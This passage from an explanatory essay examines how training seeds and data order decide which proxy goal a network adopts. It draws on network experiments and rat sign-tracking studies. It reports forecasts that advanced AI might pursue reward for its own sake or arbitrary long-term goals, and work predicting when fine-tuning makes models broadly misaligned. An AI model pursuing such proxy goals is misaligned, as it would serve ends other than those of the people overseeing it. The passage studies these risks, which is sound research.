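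The post supports this with a geometric argument like the one Scimeca and colleagues make. In a network with three weights, a goal that fixes one weight leaves a surface of solutions, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, and training is more likely to reach the surface. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than the number of solutions. Qin and colleagues' experiments give some support for this, since every run on the original data followed the linear rule at first and only some later switched to the hierarchical one.

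The post's examples explain results that were already known, which is easier than predicting new ones. The post suggests training a few hundred copies to see how the solutions are distributed. The simplicity rule also gives little guidance when two goals are about equally simple, which is when the seed is most likely to matter.

For more advanced systems, people disagree even about which candidates to consider. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes predictions that powerful AI systems will pursue reward for its own sake, follow a mixture of context-dependent habits, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Any of the three could produce high reward in training.

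Other forecasts start from the training history or the training data. Brown and Young based their model of agents' preferences on Rescorla's work on associative learning, which comes from the same branch of psychology as research on sign-tracking. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method for predicting the unintended effects of fine-tuning beforehand. In one test, the method predicted a rate of 23.2% for an unintended behaviour, and the rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%, so it correctly predicted the direction of the change but badly misjudged its size. Simpler checks based on keywords and meaning gave no warning. The method took between about a tenth and a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning.

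*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduces a benchmark for a related task, predicting from the data whether fine-tuning will make a model broadly misaligned. Its results suggest that many such failures are predictable, but its tests used supervised fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples. The paper concludes that forecasts are not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of training data.

A forecast that uses only the training data is the same for every seed, so at best it can give the odds that a run will adopt each proxy. If those odds are close to even, a developer can't reliably predict which proxy a particular run will adopt, however much the method improves.

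### When a run's outcome becomes fixed

Researchers can use a branching experiment to find out when chance stops affecting which proxy a network adopts. They train a network to some step, copy it, and continue training the copies with the examples in different orders. If the finished copies adopt the same proxy, the outcome was already fixed at that step. Repeating this from earlier and later steps shows when it became fixed.

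Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) did this with image classifiers in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They counted two finished copies as agreeing if blends of their weights had an error rate less than 2 percentage points above the copies' own average. For a small network, blends of copies made at the start of training had a much higher error rate than the copies themselves, but copies made after 3% of training agreed. Copies of a larger network trained on ImageNet began to agree when they were made after about 20% of training. Later copies have less training left in which to drift apart, so for two of the networks the researchers also trained every copy for the full length, and the results were the same.

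Networks are extremely sensitive to small changes at the very start of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network on the same examples in the same order, and altered one copy slightly, once. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to put a barrier between the finished networks. When they made the same small changes 0.5% of the way through training, the barriers were much lower.

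These experiments do not show that a network's proxy is fixed after a few per cent of training, because they measure barriers on ordinary data. Two networks can have no barrier between them and still rely on different features, as in the linear cow-and-camel model. To learn when a proxy becomes fixed, researchers would need to give the finished copies a separating test. Feng and colleagues came close to this when they continued training one half-trained language model ten times, and found that its tendency to admit failure was not yet fixed at the halfway point.

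Sensitivity doesn't always fall steadily, either. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model for 5,000 steps and made tiny changes to copies of it at different points. After a change at step 2,000 and 200 more steps of training, the altered and unaltered copies gave different answers to 28 of 200 commonsense questions, although both got 56% right. After the same change at step 4,000, all their answers matched. The model was most sensitive at a different step with each of three seeds, between steps 1,500 and 3,500.

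Many of the changed answers were probably close calls, which a slight shift in the model can reverse without changing the features it relies on. The effect was also much smaller in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, where altered copies disagreed on about 2% of next-word predictions. So the experiment shows that chance can still affect a model's answers well into training, but it doesn't show that chance can still change the model's proxy.

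Fine-tuning complicates the forecast because it starts from a model that has already been trained. Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining made image networks more stable during fine-tuning, but the most pretrained version of BERT was the least stable on two of five language tasks. A model that became stable during pretraining can therefore become less stable when the task changes.

### A lottery before fine-tuning

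*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows how much pretraining can determine the outcome of fine-tuning. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small language models, changing only the seed, on statements about distances, angles and other relations between cities, then fine-tuned each one on a new kind of question about angles. Each fine-tuning question used cities from only one group, either the Americas or the rest of the world, while the test used to distinguish the models combined cities from both.

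On new questions of the familiar kind, the median model scored 89%. On the mixed questions, the models' best scores ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. The models that failed had apparently learned to answer the familiar questions without forming a unified map of the world.

Pretraining loss was little help in finding the good models. The 27 models with the lowest loss included only two of the 15 good ones. Yang and Park had more success with a probe, a simple readout of a model's internal activity, applied before fine-tuning. The tenth of models that did best on the probe included seven of the 15. Only about a quarter of the models in that group were good, but that was well above the overall rate of about 5%.

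They also looked for when the ranking of seeds was established. They fine-tuned each model from the point where its loss first reached a certain value, and compared its score with the one it got when fine-tuned after full pretraining. The correlation between the two scores was 0.84. Some models reached that loss a third of the way through pretraining and others only at the end. For the slowest models, the two starting points were nearly the same, which must raise the correlation somewhat.

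The fine-tuning seed mattered mainly for models with intermediate scores. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each, the best stayed good and the worst stayed bad, but one intermediate model scored anywhere from 9% to 31%. Someone who knew the pretrained model could therefore forecast some runs confidently but would have to give roughly even odds for others.

A forecaster would need to know both the initial weights and the data order. Yang and Park took ten seeds and combined the initial weights of each with the data order of every other. A seed's original score did not predict how well its weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other weights. Good results came from particular combinations, and there may be no quicker way to predict how a combination will do than to run the training.

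The good models shared features of their internal representation of the cities. Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate a good model's internal activity, and continued this during fine-tuning. The poor models' scores rose from about 7% to 27% and 28%, whereas training them to imitate the good model's outputs made no difference. This result comes closer than most retraining experiments to identifying a cause that differs between runs, although an entire layer of activity is far more complicated than the single parameter *ω* in Lesaint and colleagues' rats.

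Early rankings are less informative in other kinds of model. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred image generators and scored them on how closely the statistics of their images matched those of real photographs. A seed's rank in the first half of training only weakly predicted its final rank.

### Forecasting a rat's type

Branching experiments are impossible with rats, because nobody can copy a rat on the second day of training and give the copy a different sequence of trials. If a rat's score rises from −0.2 on the second day to 0.8 on the fifth, no experiment can show whether the same rat might have ended at −0.8. Even inbred mice have had different experiences by the time training starts. Animal researchers therefore have to look for early measurements that correlate with later behaviour.

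A rat's preference in the first session is misleading if taken at face value. Most of Meyer and colleagues' rats favoured the food cup on the first day, but only 30% finished as goal-trackers. A rat's rank among the others might be more informative, since a rat that presses the lever unusually often then could still be more likely to become a sign-tracker. In the wheel-turning task, mice's early preferences do partly predict the strategies they later adopt.

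Breeding gives much better forecasts. In the lines bred for high or low activity, a rat's line nearly always predicts whether it will sign-track or goal-track, which is comparable to a 98:2 split among networks. But the breeders got this predictability by changing the population, so it doesn't help predict what an ordinary rat will do.

Sex only weakly predicts whether an ordinary rat will become a sign-tracker or a goal-tracker. In Hughson and colleagues' sample, always guessing "sign-tracker" would be right for about 38% of the rats. Guessing "sign-tracker" for females and "goal-tracker" for males would raise this only to about 40%.

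The most promising individual forecast comes from Ramos and colleagues, who measured chemicals in the thalamus before training and 24 hours after the last session. Only the earlier measurements can support a forecast, since the later ones might reflect what the rats had learned. The two sets accounted for 50% and 54% of the variation among held-out rats.

Using the earlier measurements, the model correctly classified 86% of held-out rats as sign-trackers or not. Since 17 of the 29 rats were not sign-trackers, always guessing "not a sign-tracker" would have been right 59% of the time. The improvement is large for such a small study, but choosing 12 of 22 chemicals to fit 29 rats could easily produce a good fit by chance. On all 29 rats, the same model accounted for 83% of the variation, so overfitting produced much of its apparent success there. If the held-out rats had been used to choose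 the 12 chemicals, even the 86% would be too high.

Rats that became sign-trackers tended to have more glucose in this region beforehand. Glucose alone accounted for about 18% of the variation in the index, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after Ramos and colleagues corrected for the number of chemicals they tested.

The closest counterpart in networks is Yang and Park's probe, because a rat that arrives for training is more like a pretrained network than an untrained one. It has already grown up, explored its cage and learned where food comes from. Both measurements are taken beforehand and predict the outcome better than chance, but Yang and Park could check theirs on 278 networks. Across all 278, the probe accounted for only about 10% of the variation in scores after ordinary fine-tuning.

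### What a handful of runs can rule out

Many researchers estimate the odds by training a few copies and seeing whether they agree. If a proportion *p* of runs behaves in some unusual way, the probability that none of *n* independent runs does so is

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

Suppose a behaviour appears in 1 of 500 runs, which is about as rare as the strangest preference among the 512 maze agents. A researcher who trains 100 networks has an 82% chance of missing it (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82), and would have to train about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

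By the same formula, if five runs all behave alike, the other outcome could still occur in as many as 45% of runs. At that rate, it would be absent from all five about one time in 20, because (1 − 0.45)⁵ is about 0.05.

| Runs, all with the same outcome | Highest rate of the other outcome still compatible with this, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
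| 1,500 | 0.2% |

By this standard, Scimeca and colleagues' ten runs per design are enough to show that networks usually adopt colour, but not to tell whether they would do so in 98% of runs or 80%. Langosco and colleagues report that behaviour was consistent over several seeds, which rules out even fewer possibilities.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but runs that share a pretrained model are not independent. Yang and Park found that the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variation in a larger version of their fine-tuning experiment, which used 43 randomly chosen models with ten fine-tuning seeds each. Five fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model may therefore agree simply because they have the same starting point. They help estimate the odds for that pretrained model, but they count as only one pretraining run.

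### Testing a model that exists only once

The first row of the table covers a developer who trains a large model once. Even a perfectly clear result from that run is compatible with almost any odds over other seeds. But if the developer only wants to know about the model they have, those odds no longer matter much, because they can find out what it relies on by testing it.

Running more tests on the same model can give a false impression of how reproducible its behaviour is. Dufour and colleagues trained 25 image generators and produced ten sets of images from each. Image-quality scores varied 3.2 times as much between retrained generators as between sets from one generator, so an error bar based on resampling one generator would be less than a third as wide as it should be for predicting a new run. Larger generators varied almost as much relative to their average score. These scores don't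 measure reliance on a proxy, but they show that a developer can't assume scale will make the seed unimportant.

A different weakness of separating tests is that they can distinguish only the features they separate. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents looked nearly unanimous when the alternative was a red line and divided when it was a green one. Even two sets of ordinary images can rank networks differently. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports how many images each network could classify with a mathematical guarantee that small changes would not alter the label. For networks that read handwritten digits, the results on two test sets were almost perfectly correlated. For networks trained on images of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31, so a seed that did unusually well on one set was often about average on the other.

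Developers also have to think of the right test, and *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) offers some help. Its method trains several networks on the same data and penalizes pairs that respond to the same small changes in the input, which pushes each network to rely on something different. A second penalty keeps the networks from relying on patterns that would never occur in natural images. In one example, three networks gave the same answers to most questions about photographs while using different parts of the picture.

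This method lists features that a network could rely on, and each feature suggests a separating test. It does not show how likely a network is to adopt each one, because ordinary training might never produce networks that rely on some of them. Scimeca and colleagues' shape classifiers, for instance, were good solutions, but ordinary training rarely produced them.

### Shaping the odds or testing the result

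Some of this evidence suggests that developers can use the data and the design of training to control how likely a network is to adopt each proxy. Networks favoured colour in every design that Scimeca and colleagues tried, and Qin and colleagues could make either of two grammatical rules dominate by changing which sentences the networks copied. If developers can shift a split between proxies from 50:50 to 99:1, they may not need to predict individual runs.

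Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose doing this by changing what training optimises. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes, and the simulated mouse scores 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. A mouse that always runs to the corner falls short of the best possible average by only 0.01, so training on the average hardly penalises it. In the remaining 1% of mazes, its regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is 1. Training that tries to minimise the largest regret will concentrate on those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a mouse that comes close to this minimum can't be pursuing the wrong goal in the sense they define. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training, although they didn't always fully achieve the minimum. The approach needs some mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, since a mouse that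 runs to the corner has no regret if the cheese is always there.

The opposing view is that only tests of the finished model are reliable. Teney and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, performance on familiar data can't identify which networks will do well on unfamiliar data. For example, neither pretraining loss nor accuracy on familiar questions identified the good models in Yang and Park's results. A forecast of the odds would also have been little help to someone relying on a single one of Feng and colleagues' models, which diverged despite identical starting weights.

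For a single important model, the case for testing seems stronger. A test costs far less than another training run, and even a 1% chance of the wrong proxy may be unacceptable if that outcome is dangerous. But a developer who finds the wrong proxy in a finished model has already paid for the training, and retraining with a new seed will help only if the odds of getting the right proxy are reasonably good. Developers therefore have reason to improve those odds before training, even if they don't trust estimates of them.

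Both approaches depend on someone having thought of the proxy. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on backgrounds can photograph cows on sand and either train on the pictures or test with them. Training on them makes that proxy less likely but also makes the pictures much less useful as a test, because a network may have learned to handle cows on sand without learning to ignore backgrounds in general. It is safer to keep some kinds of separating example, such as cows indoors or camels in snow, out of training and use them only for testing.
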